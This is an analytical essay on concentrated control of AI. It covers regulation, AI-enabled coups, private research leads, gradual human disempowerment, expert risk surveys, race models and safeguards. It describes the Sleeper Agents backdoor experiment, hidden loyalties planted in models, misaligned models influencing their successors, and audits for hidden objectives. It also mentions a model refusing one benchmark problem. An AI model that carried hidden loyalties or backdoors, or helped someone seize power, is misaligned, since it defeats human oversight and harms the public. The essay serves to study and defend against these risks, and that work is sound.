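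Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will ask for some kinds of regulation, so the details of each rule are better evidence than the fact that a company asked for it. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep out start-ups. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. The federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June used the same threshold but would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two industry associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected to the override.

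The companies also want different things. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, while a group that Anthropic funds campaigned for him. This division makes it less likely that the industry will capture a regulator together. One company could still do so alone, and the secret model reviews would make this especially easy because competitors can't compare how officials treated them.

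### Oversight across borders

Most chatbot use takes place outside the United States, yet American officials have the most power over the leading American developers. Other governments can regulate what those companies sell in their territory, but they can't enter a data centre in Texas or halt a training run there. If the EU ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model from Europe, Anthropic could keep improving it in the United States. Europeans would lose the service and still be exposed to cyberattacks by anyone who misused the model.

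Smaller countries have less leverage. A company might accept costly inspections to keep its customers in the EU, but probably not to keep those in Chile or Estonia alone. Smaller countries also depend on others for information. When asked who had made the cryptographic discovery and why the details were secret, the British official said those were questions "for NSA". Most governments lack the classified channel that Britain has as one of America's closest intelligence partners.

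The Chinese government requires Chinese developers to register public chatbots and checks whether the answers break its censorship rules, so it can keep a chatbot off the domestic market. Foreign governments have no say in that process. They can ban an app, but they can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

Countries have found ways to supervise other industries that cross borders. Bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions write common standards through the Basel Committee, and each enforces them at home. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, as enemies, agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. An AI model is much easier to hide than a missile, because anyone with the weights can copy them onto a few hard drives. Inspectors would probably have to watch the chips and the large data centres instead, and they would need permission from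 the governments now competing to build them.

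## How could concentrated control of AI become a catastrophe?

A company could sell half of the world's frontier AI and still have no army, police force or power to make laws. Several other things would have to happen for a large market share to lead to control over a country. A small group might use AI to seize power, or a developer might build up an overwhelming lead in private. People might also lose influence slowly, as AI takes over the work that makes governments and firms need them.

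Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to get it back. People could live comfortably in such a world. Sienicki and Sienicki also ask for separate evidence at every step of an argument for catastrophe, because showing that AI could do great damage doesn't show that society could never recover.

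### Seizing power without followers

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, carry it out badly or warn somebody. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the troops put little effort into carrying out their orders. Within hours, legislators got inside and voted to end martial law, which the Constitutional Court later credited partly to the passive behaviour of soldiers and police.

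Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. In outline, the argument is:

1. To seize a country and keep it, a leader needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom will refuse.
2. AI will become able to do those people's work, including the work of soldiers.
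3. Armies and governments will give that work to AI, or a small group will have sole use of systems strong enough to overcome them.
4. The AI will obey one person or a small group, either openly or in secret.
5. Nobody else will be able to stop them in time.
6. A very small group could therefore seize power, even in an established democracy.

Coup plotters have historically needed other people's help, but sometimes a few battalions were enough because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A democracy could lose this protection even if its army were only partly automated.

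AI could not replace all these people in 2025, and Forethought's argument is about much stronger systems. These would have to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking, and a developer would run millions of copies of them. Some of these abilities have come closer, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. The case is weaker for physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1, but building robots that could do every job a soldier does would require significant technical progress.

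AI may therefore replace officials more easily than infantry. An elected leader could put obedient AI into government offices, where it would enforce laws selectively or watch opponents more closely than human staff would have the time or will to. Such a leader could escape most checks on power without robot soldiers. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

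It is uncertain whether governments would hand over this work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that at least one government wants fewer restrictions on military AI, but that a supplier can refuse and go to court. Armies are also cautious about weapons that might fail. Forethought expects this caution to weaken in a war or an arms race, when officials may worry more about falling behind than about a coup that looks hypothetical.

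Military AI could end up obeying one person without anyone plotting it. It sounds reasonable for such a system to follow both the law and the orders of the head of state, who is often commander-in-chief. But if the designers never settle which takes priority, the system may carry out an illegal order that a human officer would have questioned. Telling it always to refuse illegal orders only partly solves this, because in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what is legal.

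A hidden loyalty would be harder to guard against. The AI would appear to serve an army or a ministry while working for somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Experiments have produced simple versions of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it openly, though. Forethought judged in 2025 that secretly giving a leading model such a loyalty would be difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice.

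That protection depends on a company needing its human employees. The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 showed how much power employees can have when it does. An executive whose researchers are mostly AI systems would face no such threat and could order one generation of models to build a hidden loyalty into the next. This is the part of Forethought's argument that depends most directly on how quickly AI takes over research.

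Other people could still stop the coup, but this would be hardest if one project were far ahead of the rest, because outsiders might lack the skill to check its models. Forethought thinks that having several equally capable companies would lower the risk but not remove it, because an official or an executive could still misuse a position inside one of them. Even if the coup succeeded, the plotters could lose power to their own AI if it had hidden goals. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead and leave everyone worse off.

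### A lead that grows in private

The second argument begins inside a company, with a model that it has not released:

1. A developer uses its best model for its own research before selling it or telling anyone about it.
2. The model speeds up research, the research produces a better model, and the developer's lead grows.
3. People outside the company don't learn how large the lead is until it is too late.
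4. The developer's models gain abilities, such as advanced hacking, that could overpower or coerce others.
5. Someone with access to the models, or a model itself, uses those abilities to take control.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned of two dangers from such internal use, which almost no rules seemed to cover at the time. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could influence the research that produces its successors, and a company could gain enormous power without any outside check or anyone noticing.

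Most safety testing happens shortly before a public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model could do harm inside the company before it reaches such a test.

The cryptography case supports part of this argument, since the public apparently heard nothing for months about discoveries from unreleased models. But Anthropic and OpenAI made those discoveries separately. If one developer had been far ahead, its rivals would probably not have found similar weaknesses at around the same time. The US government also knew, so the secret was not confined to one company.

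### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best recent evidence on this is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The test has eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described an experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the same for every participant, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. Human experts worked under the same rules. This design separated the quality of research decisions from programming skill.

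Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight problems, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused to work on one problem. On the other seven, it was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its real advantage could be small or more than fourfold.

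The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Three-month doublings would produce a sixteenfold improvement in a year, but this estimate is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which would mean a yearly improvement of anywhere from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold. Final scores, which ignore how much chip time a model used, did not accelerate and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models were getting much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their lead in the final result was growing more slowly.

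Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human experts, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, since it assumes that the trend will continue and that their eight problems represent the work of a frontier developer. They deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. A frontier developer also has to decide which problems are worth working on, and it may need thousands of chips to test whether an idea works.

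Models seem weaker at choosing problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents can anticipate which research a scientific community will go on to do. A proposal that matches no later human work may simply be original, so experts also judged these proposals without knowing where they came from. They rated the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers the agents had not anticipated. The comparison probably favours the humans, because researchers had already completed their papers and nobody had tried the AI's ideas.

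Sceptics also point out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share p of a project's time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If experiments take 60% of a project's time and AI makes them 2.3 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times faster. Even if experiments took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed 2.5 times, because the other 40% of the work would remain. AI may also speed up that work, so the bottleneck could move or disappear. The supply of chips would be harder to change, because factories still have to make the chips, however quickly a model can design better ones.

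Another objection, made by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. This is a good reason to doubt that a better model would quickly give its owner control of industry or government. The objection is weaker against a private lead forming inside an AI company, because the developer can adopt its own model the day training ends.

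Faster research doesn't necessarily widen a company's lead, because its rivals also speed up if they can buy the same model or build one nearly as good. To pull away, a company would have to keep its best model to itself, use it to make progress faster than rivals could copy, and have enough chips to test the results. No developer is known to have done this, though an unreleased model could be further ahead than outsiders realise.

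### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that happens without a coup or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. The economy serves people partly because it runs on their work and spending. For example, a shopper can buy a cup of coffee because many strangers work for wages to supply it, and because the shopper also earns wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

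Their argument, slightly shortened, has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour and thinking.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where the present system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
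5. Each change makes the others worse. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and they cannot get it back.

A government depends on its people in much the same way. It taxes their wages, recruits soldiers and police from among them, and relies on most of them to obey the law without being forced. This gives it a reason to educate and listen to them. Forethought and Kulveit et al. both compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or other resources and so needs its citizens' consent less.

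In a milder outcome, people would keep their homes and incomes, perhaps through shares or state payments, and the economy would grow quickly, but they would have less and less say in its direction. In a severe outcome, AI systems and the companies that run them would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

A thousand competing firms could produce the same result as a monopoly, because each would lose business if it kept people in jobs that AI did better or more cheaply. But concentration would make some steps toward that result easier. For example, a government that drew most of its revenue from two or three AI companies would have an obvious reason to please them.

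*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the most detailed objection. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every reaction makes the problem worse and people hardly fight back. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. Workers have fought back before, however. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

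Jedlička doubts that a loss of influence would be global and permanent, partly because political systems differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict a technology that threatens its control.

Events in 2026 support part of this objection, since the Americans who voted against data centres in November were resisting. But resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and people today would have less bargaining power than those workers did if employers no longer needed them. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost out to it, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology does.

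The comparison with oil states is suggestive but far from conclusive. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Rich democracies would also have elections, courts and the power to tax before advanced AI arrives. Voters could use that power to claim a share of AI profits while governments still depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these institutions developed when states needed their people, so nobody knows how long they would last if states no longer did.

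The last step of the argument is the weakest. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, handing decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower people if they can still replace the system or take the decisions back. A town that lets software plan its bus routes, for example, has given up very little. The danger would be much greater if nobody remembered how to do the work, if the software also advised the officials who were supposed to check it, and if reversing the change would cut off essential services. Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments and firms might gradually move toward that kind of dependence, but they don't show that people would lose every means of reversing it.

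### What 272 experts thought in 2025

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

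These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

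When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, got more votes. The experts also thought that practical safeguards would help less with power centralisation than with competition. One expert argued that this is because the companies developing AI are often in the best position to benefit from it. The four risks rated most severe have almost identical severity scores, so their order means little. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

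The survey that produced the 18% figure defined power centralisation as a concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality, so the figure is not the chance of a coup. An expert who expected a few companies to become extremely rich could give this risk a high score without expecting anyone to overthrow a government. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, damage to democracy on a global scale or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. OpenAI's investors alone could lose that much if the company failed, without anyone gaining political control.

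The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably take the subject seriously. Nearly four-fifths came from Europe or North America. The panelists know about AI but have no track record as forecasters, and specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. There are no past AI-driven takeovers to check their estimates against. The survey is good evidence that many specialists consider concentrated power one of the most serious risks from AI, but it can't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

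### From market share to political control

| Argument | Would a large market share help? | What else would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Somewhat, if many public bodies used one developer's models | AI replaces soldiers or officials, obeys a small group, and others fail to stop it |
| Private lead | Mainly by paying for chips, which investors could also do | Research keeps accelerating, rivals can't keep up, outsiders don't notice, and someone uses the lead to coerce others |
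| Gradual loss of influence | Very little, since many small firms could have the same effect | AI replaces most work, governments stop needing consent, and people lose every realistic way back |

OpenAI's 81% share of chatbot sessions is therefore poor evidence that the company could take over a country. A small company with one extraordinarily capable unreleased model might be more dangerous, and so might a president who owned no AI company but could order government departments to install obedient AI systems. Sales still matter indirectly, because they pay for research and lobbying and can make a government so dependent on a supplier that it hesitates to confront the company.

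Reasonable people who disagree only moderately about each step in a long chain can also reach very different estimates of the final probability. If an outcome requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. If each step has a 50% chance, the total is about 3%, roughly a tenth as high. There may also be other routes to the same outcome, so the total risk could be higher than the estimate for one chain.

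### Which safeguards fit which danger?

The most direct safeguard against AI that obeys one leader is to require several people to authorise its most sensitive uses. Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. If three officials each had a one-in-five chance of approving an illegal order and judged independently, all three would approve it less than 1% of the time. But they might all approve it if the president had appointed them for their loyalty. The officials therefore need to come from different institutions, such as the courts and the army.

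Models should be audited for hidden loyalties, and auditors need a great deal of access. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. The experiment is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to look for, and the model wasn't capable enough to try hard to deceive them.

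Other precautions would make a loyalty harder to plant. Different teams could control different stages of development, and several people could review the code. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model, so that any later change to the weights would leave a trace. An army could buy AI from more than one developer, so that anyone who corrupted one company's models would control only part of its forces. These measures have to bind senior executives too, since they are the most able to get around them.

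The rules that help against a lead that a company keeps secret are those that cover its internal use of AI. A company can log who uses its strongest models and for what, and report its models' abilities and its compute use to outsiders. California's reporting law covers some of this, and the draft SAFE AI Act would add government tests before internal use. Without an outside check, a company could hide its lead by writing a reassuring report.

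Sharing capabilities more widely would help against exclusive access. Forethought proposes giving legislators, auditors and oversight bodies the use of strong general models, so that presidents and chief executives are not the only ones with expert AI advice, and putting weapons research under close government oversight. Defensive hacking is harder to classify, because the same skill can be used to find flaws to repair or to exploit. Anthropic gave some defenders a head start by first limiting Mythos to selected organisations, but Anthropic chose them and most were American.

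A leader determined to seize power could try to remove all these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but thinks many people would seize power only if it were easy, so making it difficult could prevent most attempts. It also hopes that contracts with AI suppliers will restrain governments, since a government can't rewrite them alone. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how hard a government may push a supplier that tries to enforce contractual limits.

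None of this would do much about a gradual loss of influence, which could happen even if models are honest and companies obey the law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after the technology is released, through decisions about where society uses AI and how people without work get an income. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence. Governments could at least watch for early signs, such as a sustained fall in labour's share of income or a growing dependence on taxes from a few AI companies. It would make sense to settle how to share the profits while employers and governments still need most people's work, because people will have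 less to bargain with afterwards.

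## Would more AI developers be safer than a few?

If there were three frontier AI developers instead of thirty, a disaster could start in fewer places, but fewer people would be able to notice one coming or refuse to take part in it. People who take the risks of AI equally seriously therefore recommend opposite policies.

### Fewer companies to watch

A few AI developers are easier to inspect than many. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can focus on the five to ten largest developers as long as frontier training requires enormous data centres. The supply chain is also easy to monitor because many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each product under international nuclear export controls.

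Each extra developer also adds another chance for something to go wrong. If every developer had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 10% with five developers and about 33% with twenty. Real developers are not equally dangerous, and the smaller ones mostly build weaker models, though these can match the best models of the year before.

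### A race in which everyone cuts corners

Competition could also make each developer less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Three other quantities matter:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
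- **Safety (s)** is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

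Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a slightly higher risk. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. Three choose 0.67, which leaves a 33% chance of disaster, and five choose 0.4, which leaves 60%.

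Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity still at 0.5, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

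More teams usually means more danger. The exception is in the middle row, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to finish first against four rivals than against one.

Teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities is also dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. This complicates the case for more openness among developers, although the model covers openness about capabilities, not safety measures.

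In this model, a team could overtake a more capable one by taking fewer precautions, but at equilibrium the most capable team wins in all three cases. The teams all cut precautions for fear of being overtaken, and the extra risk doesn't change the order in which they finish.

AI companies publish test scores and watch each other's releases, so the bottom row probably resembles their situation best. In that case, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 lowers safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Extra teams matter only because they make a close second more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic changed places within months in 2026, so shutting down every smaller developer might do little to make the race between them safer.

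Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge or to agree on common aims, though competition law limits both. Their model assumes a single race with one winner and no government. Real developers compete again every few months, and OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without dropping out. On the other hand, the model assumes that teams suffer fully from any disaster they cause. A company that expected strangers to bear most of the harm would have less reason to be careful.

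### Open weights and misuse

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer block dangerous requests, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing them.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several frontier developers recently added restrictions to their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Similar abilities may reach open-weight models soon afterwards. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights eleven days later. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 75% more than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026).

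*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers' safety practices differ widely and that there is no commonly adopted standard for releasing advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer would have to assess a model's risks and demonstrate its safety before making it more open.

This evidence is about what people could do with the models. "Could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than saying a model has made an attack possible, and someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The argument is stronger for hacking, because the attacker needs little besides a computer. But limiting the number of American developers wouldn't have stopped a Beijing company from publishing Kimi K3, so such limits would reduce this danger only if other countries adopted similar ones.

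### What rivals and outsiders can catch

Competition can also push developers to be more careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can tell the difference. If only one project existed, few people outside it would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing.

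Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June shows how outside criticism can change a developer's conduct. When the model's safeguards flagged a request, Anthropic usually told the user that an older model would answer instead, but it switched users suspected of distillation to Opus 4.8 without telling them. AI researchers accused the company of misleading people and holding back open research. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on June 11. Because Anthropic wasn't the only supplier, the critics could take their work to another developer, though it isn't clear how much this influenced the company.

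The US export order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models the next day, but people who needed a strong model could still use OpenAI's or Google's. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the order could have removed frontier AI from the market.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare relying on a few models to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a worm that exploited one flaw could infect computers everywhere. They add that if only a few companies could build advanced models, only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for the deepest safety research.

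### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many people or organisations rely on the same model and so share its errors. If every bank used the same model to assess loan applications, an applicant it wrongly rejected could not get a loan anywhere. Having more developers should help, but only if their models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two good models will naturally agree on many right answers.

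| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Suppose a hospital asks two models every question and investigates whenever their answers differ. Of 100 questions that both models get wrong, the hospital would catch 67 if the models chose their wrong answers at random, but only 40 if they disagreed at the rate Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

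Buying the second model from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on Helm, and about 7 points more often on HuggingFace. Accurate models also agreed on errors more often than weak ones, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer agreed on errors more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

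A third test concerned hiring. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. When all the firms used the same model, far more applicants received none.

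Yet more model diversity wasn't always better. When each simulated firm had one job to fill, firms hired the best applicants by using the latest models from several companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection, but their greater accuracy made up for this. Applicants who found jobs were also more likely to get one they preferred when all the firms used a single model, because the same few people received several offers and could choose.

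The models in the hiring test date from 2024, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. Some wrong answers would tempt anyone, so two models can share an error without having much else in common. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that ten developers would provide ten independent opinions. Having several suppliers protects customers much better against a shutdown than against a mistake all the models make.

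### One Western project

The most drastic way to reduce the number of developers would be to combine them. Belfield proposes that the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs. It would resemble the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States leads. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme has become notorious for delays and overspending.

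Belfield ranks three kinds of project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Quality | Private company | One country | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's own judgements, presented as a contribution to a debate. Belfield marks the private companies down for racing but gives them little credit for watching each other. A partnership between the United States and its allies also looks less feasible now than in 2024. Washington cut its allies off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and a partnership would offer them little protection if one member could lock out the others. Belfield thinks the allies have some leverage, because the United States needs Dutch lithography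 machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

Forethought reached the opposite conclusion, though with little confidence. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it could prompt China to speed up. The project could spend more on protecting its model weights and would have fewer security systems to defend, but it would also attract more determined thieves. Forethought was more confident that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power, because it would have no Western rival and would work more closely with the US government.

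A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and its founders could limit its right to lobby or make money. But these limits would depend on policy, and a government could drop them once the project became powerful. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, whatever the government's policy. Belfield expects several governments to restrain one another inside a joint project, while Forethought doubts that any internal check would survive, but neither can cite a real example.

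### A few regulated companies

A less drastic plan would keep the existing developers and license their work. Belfield suggests starting with risk assessments before the largest training runs, then adding stricter security, audits of data centres and official approval before release. An international agency could check that each country enforced these rules, and countries that refused would not receive advanced chips.

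This plan keeps some competition and gives regulators a manageable number of companies to inspect. In the race model, it would set a minimum level of safety that no team could go below to get ahead. It would also favour the companies that already have licences, and it requires a regulator those companies can't capture.

The plan depends on chips remaining scarce and essential. Belfield says it would be much less convincing if better methods let developers train strong models with far less computing power.

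### Wide access with stronger defences

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the barrier to fail. In a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. Models that anyone can use are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions can delay misuse by only about that long.

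Belfield would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. Both sides have a point because they describe different stages. A shortage of chips can stop most groups from training a frontier model, but they can copy a published model without any training.

Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and governments could track hazardous materials. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use AI to find their own weaknesses before criminals do. These defences work whichever developer's model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker doesn't use AI.

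Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) and announced STABL, a research organisation to develop it. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and want to measure whether it can automate AI research. They still expect capable models to remain widely available and consider resilience the most neglected defence.

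The difficulty is that defences take time to build, because they depend on thousands of organisations, many of them short of money and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at coordinating this kind of work. If a hospital needs three years to replace its old systems and a dangerous ability spreads in six months, the hospital will be exposed for two and a half years. A few months' head start is valuable to defenders in those circumstances, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early government testing could provide one.

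They also concede that openness might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their case is strongest when the threat comes from hackers and other human attackers, and weakest when it comes from an AI that one careless developer could lose control of.

### What the companies say, and what they sell

Sam Altman has made the risk of concentrated control over AI one of his main public themes. In August 2026 he said on the *Relentless* podcast that it would be "very, very bad" if a single company or government controlled AI. Later that month he warned that most people could lose their say in how AI changes the world, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). He also complained about people who would trade liberty for safety, which Wheatley interpreted as a reference to Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

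By November, Altman was saying that AI could go badly wrong if people lost control of it or if one person, company or country became far too powerful. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reported that he preferred several competing AI efforts. NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"* quoted him as saying in the same interview, "I don't think only us having it is good either."

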